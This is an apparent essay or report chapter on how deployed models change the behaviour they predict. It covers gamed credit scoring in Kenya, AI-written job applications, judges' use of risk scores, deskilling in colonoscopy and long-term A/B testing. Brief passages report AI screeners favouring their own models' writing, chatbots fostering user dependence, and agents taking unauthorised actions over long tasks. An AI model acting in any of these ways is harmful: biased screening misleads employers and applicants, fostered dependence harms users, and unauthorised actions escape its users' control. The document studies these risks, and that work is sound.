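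Old records may show that people who use little of their credit limit rarely default. That could be because low debt makes repayment easier, or because careful people keep their debts low and would repay anyway. A model gets the same held-out score either way, but the results will differ once people start using less of their limit to get loans. To learn what causes repayment, the lender could, for example, raise the limits of some randomly chosen borrowers and compare their defaults with everyone else's.

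A feature that people can game may still be worth using if the people the model is meant to select find it easiest to change. Their effort to change it then helps identify them, as earning a difficult qualification can.

### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested a rule that anticipates gaming on real people. The setting resembled the phone apps that lend money in Kenya, which use records of calls, texts and other phone use to estimate who will repay. The researchers couldn't legally make loans, so they paid people according to what an app guessed about them. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and proceeded in four steps:

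1. In some weeks, the app recorded how people used their phones and paid them the same whatever they did.
2. In other weeks, it paid for one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. This showed how easily people could change each behaviour.
3. The researchers trained two kinds of rule to predict characteristics such as income and intelligence. An ordinary rule minimised the error on unrewarded behaviour. A robust rule minimised the error expected after people had responded to the rule itself.
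4. Participants could then earn up to 1,000 shillings a week if the app guessed, say, that they had a high income. The researchers chose at random who faced which rule, and who saw its formula along with a calculator for trying out different behaviour.

The robust rule uses a simple model of how people respond. If a rule pays β for each unit of a behaviour, and changing the behaviour by d units costs a person ½cd², the person's best choice is d = β/c. The researchers estimated c at 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call, in US cents. Under this model, paying 2 cents for each would lead an average participant to send about 57 more texts a week but make only about 4 more calls. In the income rule, the robust method therefore cut the weight on texts sent by almost three-quarters and left the weight on calls nearly unchanged.

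The table shows the typical error in the payments, averaged over all the characteristics.

| Data | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks without rewards | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| In use, formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| In use, formula shown | $4.64 | $4.13 |

The ordinary rule was slightly better on unrewarded behaviour, which is the only kind in old records. When participants could see the formula, the robust rule had 11% less error than the ordinary rule (p = 0.021). Showing the formula raised the ordinary rule's error by 23%, but switching to the robust rule at the same time limited the increase to 9.3%.

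The experiment is good evidence that a test on past behaviour can pick the wrong rule, but weaker evidence about the size of the problem. For income alone, the difference between the rules could easily be due to chance. The researchers' model also predicted that showing people the ordinary rules would raise the rules' error to $7.78, but the actual increase was much smaller. Each challenge lasted less than a week, whereas people who need a loan have more time to learn and often more to gain.

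Retraining would not have been a dependable substitute for the robust rule. In the researchers' simulations, a rule retrained after each round of gaming performed almost as well as the robust rule after about four rounds, then got worse. The rule for intelligence ended up worse than if they had never retrained it.

A developer may not be able to run such an experiment before release. Björkegren and colleagues also asked 171 people to guess how much Kenyans would change each behaviour for money. The costs implied by their guesses correlated at only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulation, rules based on the guesses still did much better than the ordinary rule for one characteristic and about as well for another.

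### Job applicants with AI

Generative AI has made it very easy for job applicants to adapt a cover letter to each job. In April 2023 the job site Freelancer.com gave members on certain paid plans a tool that writes a cover letter for a particular job with one click. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million applications from the months before and after, measuring how closely each letter's keywords matched the job advertisement. The match improved for workers with access to the tool, and it improved most for those who had tailored their letters least before.

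Employers couldn't see who had used the tool. The correlation between tailored letters and employer replies fell by 52%, and it also fell for letters written without the tool. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores on the site, whose correlation with replies rose by 22%. This shift may favour established workers over newcomers.

These employers were people, and the change appeared within a month. A screening model trained on earlier applications would presumably have kept scoring tailored letters highly until someone retrained it. The study measured how employers responded but didn't measure how well the workers did their jobs. It found no change in overall hiring or in the share of jobs completed.

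Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, work out in theory how an employer should respond when applicants polish their applications. They assume that, among applicants with the same qualifications, polishing skill is unrelated to ability at the job. They also take account of what applicants spend on polishing when comparing hiring rules. As applicants differ more in polishing skill, the best rule approaches selection on qualifications and work history alone, however cleverly the employer uses written material. Before that limit, written material still has some value, and the employer can capture most of it by admitting the best-qualified people directly and giving some of the others an optional route with demanding written requirements.

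An employer that ignores the burden on applicants may keep asking for polished material that no longer affects whom it hires. Qian and Yu show that applicants could then spend almost as much on applying as the job is worth to them. They also cite evidence that AI helps weaker applicants most, so their assumption may not hold in practice.

When an AI system screens job applications, an applicant's choice of writing tool may affect the result. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports a preference that doesn't depend on the candidate's quality, and *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) examines how such systems tend to prefer their own writing. An applicant who happened to use a chatbot the screener favors would have an advantage unrelated to the job.

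Some adaptation corrects a screener's mistakes. In interviews for *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026), job seekers described asking ChatGPT which keywords an employer's system might look for. One feared that such systems could reject the best candidates for using the wrong buzzwords. If a qualified person adds the missing word for a skill she has, the screening becomes more accurate.

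Other applicants leave. *Better Together* (2025) reports that 75% of applicants dropped out when they were required to complete an AI interview of 30 to 40 minutes. The paper also cites a 2026 trial with about 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs. In that trial, requiring applicants to record an interview for an AI system to evaluate reduced the number who continued by about 53%, and the loss was concentrated among women and the most qualified. An employer that tested its interview model only on people who had completed the interview would miss this loss.

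### What limits adaptation

The most obvious limit on adaptation is how hard a behaviour is to change. Participants in Kenya could easily send more texts but found it much harder to change the average length of their calls. In simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, using only features that are hard to change sometimes made predictions worse, because easily changed behaviour also contains useful information.

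Many people also don't know the rule and guess wrong. When the rule was hidden, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour went against what it rewarded, compared with 26% when it was shown. For example, the hidden income rule rewarded making more calls and sending fewer texts, but participants who faced it did the opposite on average. Most of the individual estimates are too imprecise to rely on, but there is little sign that people could work out the rule for themselves.

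Explaining a model to people doesn't always help them respond to it well. In focus groups for the Kenyan experiment, people had trouble with decimals and complicated arithmetic, so the researchers rounded the formulas, according to the online appendix by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026). In a user study for *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024), most participants responded suboptimally even after an explanation of how much each feature mattered. A developer who assumes that everyone will respond perfectly may therefore raise the threshold too far and reject qualified applicants who never tried to game the model.

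People also differ in how easily they can adapt. In Kenya, people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th. A score can therefore partly measure how good people are at raising it.

### The price of secrecy

Many lenders keep their rules secret for this reason, and secrecy can protect accuracy. In Kenya, while their formulas stayed hidden, the ordinary rules had only slightly more error in use than on unrewarded behaviour. In Colombia, after local officials learned the formula that decided who qualified for social programmes, manipulation reached the equivalent of 7% of the national health and social security budget, according to a study that Björkegren and colleagues cite.

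Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy isn't a robust solution, because rules leak and outsiders can work them out from the decisions. One fraudster did this to a phone lender in Africa by using 30 SIM cards to study its approvals for several months, and then took $30,000 in a day. An ordinary borrower can't run that kind of experiment, so secrecy hinders honest applicants more than a determined cheat. Applicants who guess the rules wrong may put effort into changes that lower their scores.

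Keeping the scoring criteria secret also makes decisions hard to contest. A woman who doesn't know that a lender counts missed calls can't explain that her phone was broken that month. European data protection law requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) suggests applicants may care about who decides and what they can do about a rejection, as well as accuracy.

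A lender could compromise through partial disclosure, for example by saying which features count but not how much each one matters. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) models a decision maker who reveals only a set of possible rules that includes the real one, and proves that finding the best set to reveal is NP-hard in general. The lender has less reason to hide how it uses features that cause repayment, because borrowers who improve those features become more likely to repay.

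## When the people using the model change how they decide

People who use a model adapt to it, as do the people it scores. In hospitals and courts, a nurse or judge usually sees the model's output and then makes the decision. Tests on past cases evaluate the output rather than that decision, although only the decision affects the patient or defendant.

A nurse who receives one of Stanford's deterioration alerts has to notice it, interpret it, and then follow or override its advice. Only about one alert in five was right, but she might read a score of 65 as a 65% risk. Over the following months she may come to depend on the alerts or learn to ignore them, and either habit can change how she treats patients who never trigger one.

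### Virginia's judges

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, it set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison to a lighter punishment, such as probation. The state's sentencing commission built a points-based risk score to identify which offenders to divert, and introduced it statewide in July 2002. The score covered people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud for whom the sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. It predicted whether they would be convicted of another felony within three years. If a defendant scored below a certain line, court staff ticked a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the judge's cover sheet, but judges were free to ignore the recommendation.

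In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied how Virginia's judges used risk scores. The judges did not always see a score, because staff filled in the form for only about 70% of the defendants who seemed eligible. In a survey, only half of the state's judges said they always or almost always considered the result, and one likened doing so to going to psychics.

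The score still had some influence. Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just below and just above the cutoff, much as Gallo and colleagues did with Stanford's alerts. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The *Online Appendix* to the published version of the study (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023) gives the difference in sentence length as 1.75 months (95% confidence interval about 0.2 to 3.3). But judges diverted only 44% of the defendants who had a tick.

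To find the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible defendants with ineligible ones, such as people convicted of assault, before and after the score was introduced. Anything else that changed sentencing in those years should have affected both groups, so the difference between the two groups' changes in sentencing estimates the effect of the score. The table uses the figures in the appendix.

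| Outcome | Change for eligible defendants, relative to the others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to jail or prison | +1.0 points | −0.7 to +2.7 |
| New felony conviction within three years of sentencing | +0.8 points | −0.3 to +1.9 |

The score therefore produced no net fall in incarceration and no robust fall in reoffending. When Stevenson and Doleac counted three years from release instead of from sentencing, new convictions rose by 1.6 points, though new charges showed no clear change. In the abstract of the version published in 2024, they likewise report no detectable gains in public safety and no detectable fall in incarceration.

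The tick kept some people out of jail without lowering the total because judges also reacted when it was missing. They seem to have taken an empty box as a warning. The commission had designed the score only to make sentences lighter, but in the 2019 version of the study, sentences became about 7% shorter for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and about 10% longer for the fifth with the highest.

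The reverse happened with a separate score for sex offenders, which could only raise the maximum recommended sentence. After its introduction, sentences for rape became about 24% shorter on average, apparently because judges became more lenient towards defendants whose scores didn't trigger an increase.

Another study, of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions, found that the recommendations made low-risk offenders 16% more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes and 11% more likely for fraud (Tulane University, 2024). This fits the comparison of offenders just above and below the cutoff. The net effect also depends on how judges sentenced offenders who received no recommendation.

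#### What full compliance would have done

Simulations had predicted much larger benefits. The New York bail simulation, which assumed that judges would follow every recommendation, predicted up to a quarter less crime with the same number of people in jail. Stevenson and Doleac also simulated full compliance in Virginia. In one version, every defendant with a tick avoided jail and prison, and the incarceration rate among eligible defendants fell by about 19 percentage points. Two other versions, with different assumptions about the sentences, gave a fall of about 7 points, and a fourth gave a rise of about 5.

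Reality differed from the simulation partly because judges were lenient towards young people. Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's score, more than the 9 points for having been in jail or prison five or more times as an adult. Youth predicts reoffending well, but courts have long treated it as a reason for mercy. Among defendants with the same score and the same recommended sentence, those under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to be diverted.

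The score still raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by about 4 percentage points relative to older defendants'. If judges had fully complied with the score, the increase would have been 15 points according to the paper's 2019 version, or 8 to 16 points according to the published version's appendix, depending on the assumptions. Judges therefore shielded young people from much of the score's effect. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that earlier research counted this leniency as a prediction error, and so overestimated both judges' errors and the benefits of correcting them.

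The score was also a weak predictor, with an AUC of 0.579. A machine-learning model with more information reached only 0.591, so a better formula wouldn't have helped much. Full compliance would presumably have changed who went to prison far more than it changed the crime rate. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that prison had made people more likely to reoffend, which could have cancelled out the benefits. Defendants just above the cutoff, who were more likely to be locked up, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years.

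The paper found no clear statewide change in racial disparities. But in the courts that responded most to the score, the paper's 2019 version estimated that sentences for Black defendants grew by about 17% relative to those for white defendants.

Judges also used the score less over time. The jump in sentences at the line was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods it was too small to distinguish from zero. Judges diverted 45–50% of low-risk defendants in the early years, but only 35–40% by 2017. The novelty and the training may have worn off, or judges may have decided that the score didn't help them. The before-and-after comparison covers the first two years, when the score had the most influence, so the score's effect was probably even smaller later.

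*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, concludes that such tools have had "modest or nonexistent" effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. But Kentucky's judges responded strongly to a change that involved no new prediction.

### Recommendations without new predictions

Kentucky has scored defendants' risk before trial since 1976. The version it introduced in March 2011 used twelve questions to produce a score from 0 to 24. Judges saw only whether the risk was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24). They then decided whether to set money bail, which keeps defendants in jail unless they can pay.

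In June 2011 a new law recommended no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for those at high risk. The scoring stayed the same, so a held-out test of the score would have given the same result the day before the law and the day after.

The judges' decisions changed a lot. Just before the law, they released only 32% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, according to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025). *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared the change in these cases with the change in high-risk ones and found that the policy increased lenient decisions by 50%. From 32%, that would mean a rise to about 48%.

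Part of the increase may have come from judges who had ignored the score until the law required them to consider it. Albright estimates that judges were already using it in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the remaining cases, the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30–40% among defendants near the high-risk cutoff. Leniency also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced only minor charges and had no risk factors. Judges hardly needed a score to see that these defendants were low-risk, so this is good evidence that the recommendation itself affected their decisions.

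Albright argues that the recommendation reduced the blame a judge would face for a mistake. The mistake is visible when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but not when a judge jails someone who would have behaved well. After June 2011, a judge who released a defendant could point to the legislature's advice. Several Virginia judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score protected them in a similar way. The Kentucky data fit this explanation, but they are better evidence of what judges did than of why they did it.

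A hospital could cause the same kind of change by rewording an alert. Nurses may respond very differently to "Risk score 65" and "Call a doctor now", even when both come from the same model with the same AUC.

### Whether overrides help

Suppose a model recommends one of two actions. Let a be the share of its recommendations that are right, s the share of right recommendations that people follow, and o the share of wrong ones that they override. The share of final decisions that are right is

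a × s + (1 − a) × o.

A held-out test can estimate a, but not s or o. The invented figures in the table show how much the other two matter.

| How people use the model | Model right (a) | Right advice followed (s) | Wrong advice overridden (o) | Final decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They follow everything | 80% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| They override selectively | 80% | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| They override at random | 80% | 82% | 18% | 69% |
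| They get a better model with unfamiliar errors | 85% | 90% | 10% | 78% |

The selective users and the random ones both override 18% of the recommendations, so the override rate can't show whether overrides help. In the last row, developers have replaced the model with a more accurate one. Users had learned where the old model was weak but don't yet recognise the new model's mistakes, so their decisions get worse, even though a test on past cases would favour the new model.

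In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) measured the quality of real overrides by bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The judges saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain, and they often disagreed with the recommendation. The researchers defined misconduct as missing court or getting arrested for a new crime.

Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Otherwise, a judge who preferred to release more people would look like a poor predictor. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, for example, the researchers estimated how much misconduct would have followed if the algorithm had chosen which 80 to release. Outcomes were missing for jailed defendants, so the researchers relied on the results of more lenient judges, as Kleinberg and colleagues did in New York.

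On average, overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done alone, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges chose their overrides no better than at random.

The better judges had about as much experience as the others and overrode the algorithm about as often for defendants with similar files. They seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to memorable cases. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they jailed more low-risk defendants, which did not detectably reduce misconduct.

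These results depend on the estimates for jailed defendants, though they held up under several methods and definitions of misconduct. They also depend on the law, which lets bail judges in this city consider only the risk of misconduct, so it is fair to score them on that alone. The 90% figure shouldn't be applied to sentencing in Virginia, where a judge may override the model intending to spare a 19-year-old.

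Findings from other fields are mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite one study in which hiring managers who often overrode a test made worse hires, and another in which physicians and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they knew more. In a third study, an AI system's predictions did not improve radiologists' decisions on average unless the radiologists also had contextual information about the patient.

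### Reliance and loss of skill

A person can correct a model only if they still check its output and can still do the task without it. Checking a very good model is tedious because errors are rare. Someone who checks every answer from a model that is wrong 2% of the time will find an error in only one of every 50 cases on average, and may reasonably start to check less. People can then accept wrong advice that they would have rejected on their own, which is called over-reliance. People who depend on a tool for long enough may also become worse at the task, which researchers call deskilling.

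The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera while AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

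In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied how doctors who regularly used AI software performed without it. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. It included only examinations done without AI, 795 in the three months before the software arrived and 648 in the three months after.

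| Period | Examinations without AI | With an adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |

The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other recorded factors.

The main criticism is that the study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the software. The detection rate might have fallen anyway because of the season, a change in the mix of patients or some other trend. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also said there were several reasons to be cautious about blaming AI alone, in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have searched less carefully because they had grown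 used to the software's prompts. If so, a few weeks without it might restore their performance.

The study is therefore a reason to look for deskilling elsewhere, but its estimate of the effect's size could be far off. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports more recent signs of it among physicians and software engineers. It also cites a survey in which 77% of American physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI, but the survey measures concern rather than performance.

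If the Polish estimate is right, a clinic could lose more from deskilling than it gains from the software. Suppose that, compared with before the clinic adopted the software, the detection rate is 3 points higher when the software is on and 6 points lower when it is off. The clinic would find more adenomas overall only if it used the software in more than two-thirds of examinations. Testing the software on recorded videos would show only the benefit.

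The software could also make doctors better at finding growths. Each time it marks one that a doctor overlooked, the doctor sees an example of what to look for. A trainee might learn faster, or might never learn to search without help. A prospective trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examines both possibilities in doctors with different levels of experience. It uses a simpler measure from Norway's national registry, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds a polyp of at least 5 mm.

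### Data that would tell these cases apart

Most organisations record only the model's output and the final decision. To find out what the output changed, they also need to know what the person would have decided without it. A hospital could ask nurses to write down their own judgement before they see the model's score, then record the score, the final decision and the patient's outcome. Writing down a judgement may make people think harder, so the hospital should ask for it in only a random sample of cases.

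| What is happening | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Overrides correct the model | People reject its wrong advice more often than its right advice |
| People rely on it too much | They abandon correct first judgements after seeing wrong advice |
| People ignore it | Their final decisions match their first judgements, whatever the output |
| People learn where it is weak | Over months, they reject more of its wrong advice but no more of its right advice |
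| People lose skill | Over months, their judgements without the model get worse, compared with those of colleagues who don't use it |

In a court, the selective labels problem would remain, so the comparison would need a method like that of Angelova and colleagues. In a hospital, a successful alert can look like a false alarm, so experts may have to judge some of the advice without relying on the patient's outcome.

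Measuring staff's skill requires them to work regularly without the model, on cases they don't pick for being easy. A stronger version of the Polish study would introduce the software at some centres a year later than at others and follow all of them through the same seasons. It would also switch the software off for several weeks at the end, to see whether the doctors' detection rates recovered.

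## Slow effects and side effects that the test does not measure

Some effects of a system, such as a loss of skill, may appear only after a test has ended. A longer test can detect these, but not effects on quantities that nobody records.

A late effect can reverse a result. Suppose a company changes its news app, and each active user immediately spends 3% more time on it, but the share of users who return from one week to the next falls from 95% to 94%. The table shows what happens to 1,000 users of each version if no new users join.

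| Weeks after the change | Users left, old version | Users left, new version | Total use of new version against old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | +3.0% |
| 2 | 903 | 884 | +0.8% |
| 3 | 857 | 831 | −0.2% |
| 13 | 513 | 447 | −10% |
| 26 | 264 | 200 | −22% |

After t weeks, use of the new version is 1.03 × (0.94/0.95)ᵗ times use of the old one. A two-week A/B test of total use would show more use of the new version. If the company added up all use since the start, the new version would stay ahead until the seventh week.

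The return rate falls in the first week, so the company could have noticed this in a two-week test. But with 1,000 users in each group, a one-percentage-point difference is about as large as its standard error. The company would need roughly 10,000 users in each group to be fairly sure the difference was real, and it would have to check the return rate as well as total use.

### Measuring how users change

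Google faced this problem with advertisements. Showing more ads can bring in more clicks immediately, but users who see too many poor ones learn to ignore ads. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) defines the long-term effect of a change as its impact after full launch, once users have adjusted their behaviour. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how Google measured this effect.

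Simply running an A/B test for longer didn't work well. What users learned had a small effect on clicks compared with the direct effect of the extra advertisements, and the direct effect itself changed with the season and with other updates. The researchers therefore added a second stage:

1. For about three months, show one random group the usual advertisements and another group more of them.
2. Then show both groups the same advertisements. Any remaining difference in clicks must come from what users learned in the first stage.

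This method gives no result until the end. To track the learning over time, Google also picked a new random sample of users each day and showed them the extra advertisements for that day only. These users saw the same pages as the long-exposed group, but almost all their past experience was with the usual version. The difference in clicks between the two groups on a given day showed how much the long-exposed group had learned so far.

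Users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a curve close to

change after t weeks = L × (1 − e^(−kt)),

where L is the eventual change and k is the speed of learning. If half of the change takes six weeks, a two-week test captures only about a fifth of it. The experiments led Google to cut the number of advertisements on its mobile pages by about 50% over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues report was good for both users and the business.

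Complete reversals seem to be uncommon. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The participants largely agreed that the size of an effect often changes over time but its direction rarely does. Microsoft, for example, reported in 2012 that it could find no experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. The exceptions often involve the quality of content.

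| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook ranked posts for a random group with fewer quality signals, such as the one against clickbait | More activity after a month | Less activity after two years |
| Facebook sent people only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |

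The experts' impression may be somewhat too reassuring. Long experiments are expensive, and companies usually stop any test with a very large early effect, so the long experiments on record aren't a fair sample. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. The workshop also focused on business outcomes, and a product can keep its users while making them worse off.

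### Predicting late effects from early ones

A company can't wait two years before every decision, so it usually relies on a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that stands in for a later one. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into a single forecast. Write S for the early measurements, X for what was known about a person beforehand and Y for the late outcome. The method starts with older records that contain all three, and uses them to estimate the surrogate index:

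μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].

This is the average late outcome among people with those early measurements and that background. The researchers then calculate the index for everyone in a new randomised experiment, where Y is still unknown:

estimated long-term effect = average index with the change − average index without it.

Suppose old records from the news app show that people who are still active in the second week use it for 40 hours over the next six months, while the others use it for 5. If a change lowers second-week activity by one percentage point, the index predicts a loss of 0.01 × (40 − 5) = 0.35 hours per user.

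#### What the index assumes

The experiment must assign people at random, or at least in a way that recorded information fully explains. The method also needs two assumptions. Surrogacy means that the early measurements capture the whole effect, so two people with the same S and X have the same expected outcome whether or not they got the change. Comparability means that the early measurements predict the late outcome equally well in the old records and the new experiment.

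Athey and colleagues illustrate a failure of surrogacy with clickbait. In the old records, people who click on an informative advertisement often buy the product. A clickbait advertisement gets more clicks without making anyone more interested in the product, so an index based on clicks predicts too many sales. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website to the index would reduce the error.

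They also derive the size of the error. If the experiment gives the change to half of its participants and only surrogacy fails, then

true effect − index estimate = E[4ρ(1 − ρ) × d].

Here d is the difference in late outcome that the change makes between people with the same S and X, and ρ is the share of such people who got the change. If the change doesn't affect the early measurements, ρ is 0.5 for everyone, the weight 4ρ(1 − ρ) is 1, and the index misses the entire effect.

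The diabetes drug rosiglitazone is a well-known medical example of this danger. Regulators approved it in 1999 and 2000 after short trials showed that it lowered blood sugar. Pooled results from later trials linked it to heart attacks, a harm that blood sugar readings couldn't reveal.

The index can also fail even when the early measurements carry the whole effect. People with a lot of free time may use an app more this week and also be more likely to keep it next year. The old records would then exaggerate how much extra early use increases retention. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that this kind of hidden confounding can contribute to a "surrogate paradox", in which a change raises early engagement but lowers long-term retention.

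Index values can stop being comparable because staff learn what raises the index. One workshop participant described a team that finds a link between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60, then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises but no longer predicts whether people will stay.

#### How well it has worked

Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside County, a randomised trial compared 4,405 people in the programme with 1,040 outside it. Over nine years, the programme raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers built their index from the records of 13,725 people in three other places and checked how soon they could have used it to estimate the nine-year effect correctly.

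| Data available | Index's estimate of the nine-year effect | Average effect so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 1.1 points | 4.9 points |
| 3 quarters | 4.2 points | 10.4 points |
| 6 quarters | 6.1 points | 11.7 points |
| 12 quarters | 6.5 points | 10.8 points |

After six quarters, the index was close to the actual nine-year average effect, while the effect measured by then was almost twice as large. After one quarter, the index was badly wrong, though its standard error of 0.3 points made it look precise. Only someone who already knew the nine-year result could tell that six quarters were enough. The researchers' check found that comparability didn't quite hold at six quarters. Without the surrogacy assumption, the same data would have been consistent with anything from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4.

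*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tried a simple version of the index on 200 A/B tests at Netflix, using the first 14 days to predict the average result over 63 days. The predicted and actual results led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. The index found 65% of the changes that the 63-day results supported, and those results supported 79% of the changes it recommended. It never recommended a change that turned out to be significantly harmful. This is good evidence for using the method on routine changes, but the test was fairly easy because about four in five of the 63-day results weren't significant and the first 14 days made up 22% of the outcome being predicted.

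Other results vary with the setting. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates from the index after the first month were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. But *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) reports a clear violation of surrogacy in data from real experiments. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) simulated a surrogate that worked against the outcome. The index gave an effect of −0.09 when the true effect was 0.41, and none of its confidence intervals contained the true value, though a diagnostic check detected the problem every time.

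A company therefore still needs some long experiments to find out whether its index works. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is "no substitute" for them. They add that an index tends to work only for the kinds of changes used to build it. An index built from changes to notifications, for example, could be very misleading about a new ranking algorithm.

### Long conversations and long tasks

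Deployment simulation generates only one new reply, so it can miss language model failures that appear only after many steps. *CoMPASS* (2026) uses longer conversations to test for one such failure, encouraging a user's dependence. Its simulated users are isolated from other people and come to depend almost totally on the chatbot. These cases are extreme by design, so they can show whether a model encourages dependence but not how often ordinary users become dependent.

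For agents, task length matters even if the model's behaviour never changes. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance at each step of doing something its user hasn't authorised. It will do so at least once in about 2% of 20-step tests but in 63% of 1,000-step tasks. Developers can calculate this in advance if the risk is the same at every step. But if the risk grows during a task, for example because the agent builds on an early mistake or loses track of its instructions, they can only measure it with long runs.

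#### Trials of chatbot use

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the study, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels.

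Participants chose how long to talk, however, so people who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may have talked more. Average loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could have caused either change.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomised the chatbot's personality. They adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, to produce five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday.

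In the first session, participants rated the warmer versions of the chatbot 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Participants also became sadder about ending their conversations, and this sadness grew faster with the warmer versions. Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. A one-day test would have overstated the lasting appeal of a warm chatbot and missed the growing attachment.

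Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that the warmer versions produced one additional case for every 23 users. They identified this pattern from questionnaire answers, and it isn't a diagnosis of addiction.

Four weeks may still be too short to reveal slow effects. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a site for chatting with artificial characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept up heavier or more personal use had slightly lower well-being, which the researchers attributed mainly to spending less time with others in person. But they measured well-being and time with others in the same follow-up survey, so unhappiness may have led people to withdraw. Almost two-thirds of the original participants had also dropped out.

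Other studies found benefits. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a six-week study in which students given a wellness chatbot improved in well-being compared with students who weren't, and another in which texting a chatbot every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen person. A chatbot can therefore look helpful or harmful depending on what people would otherwise have done. The trials so far give good evidence that attachment to a chatbot can grow while its appeal fades, but only weak evidence that ordinary use lowers well-being.

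### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

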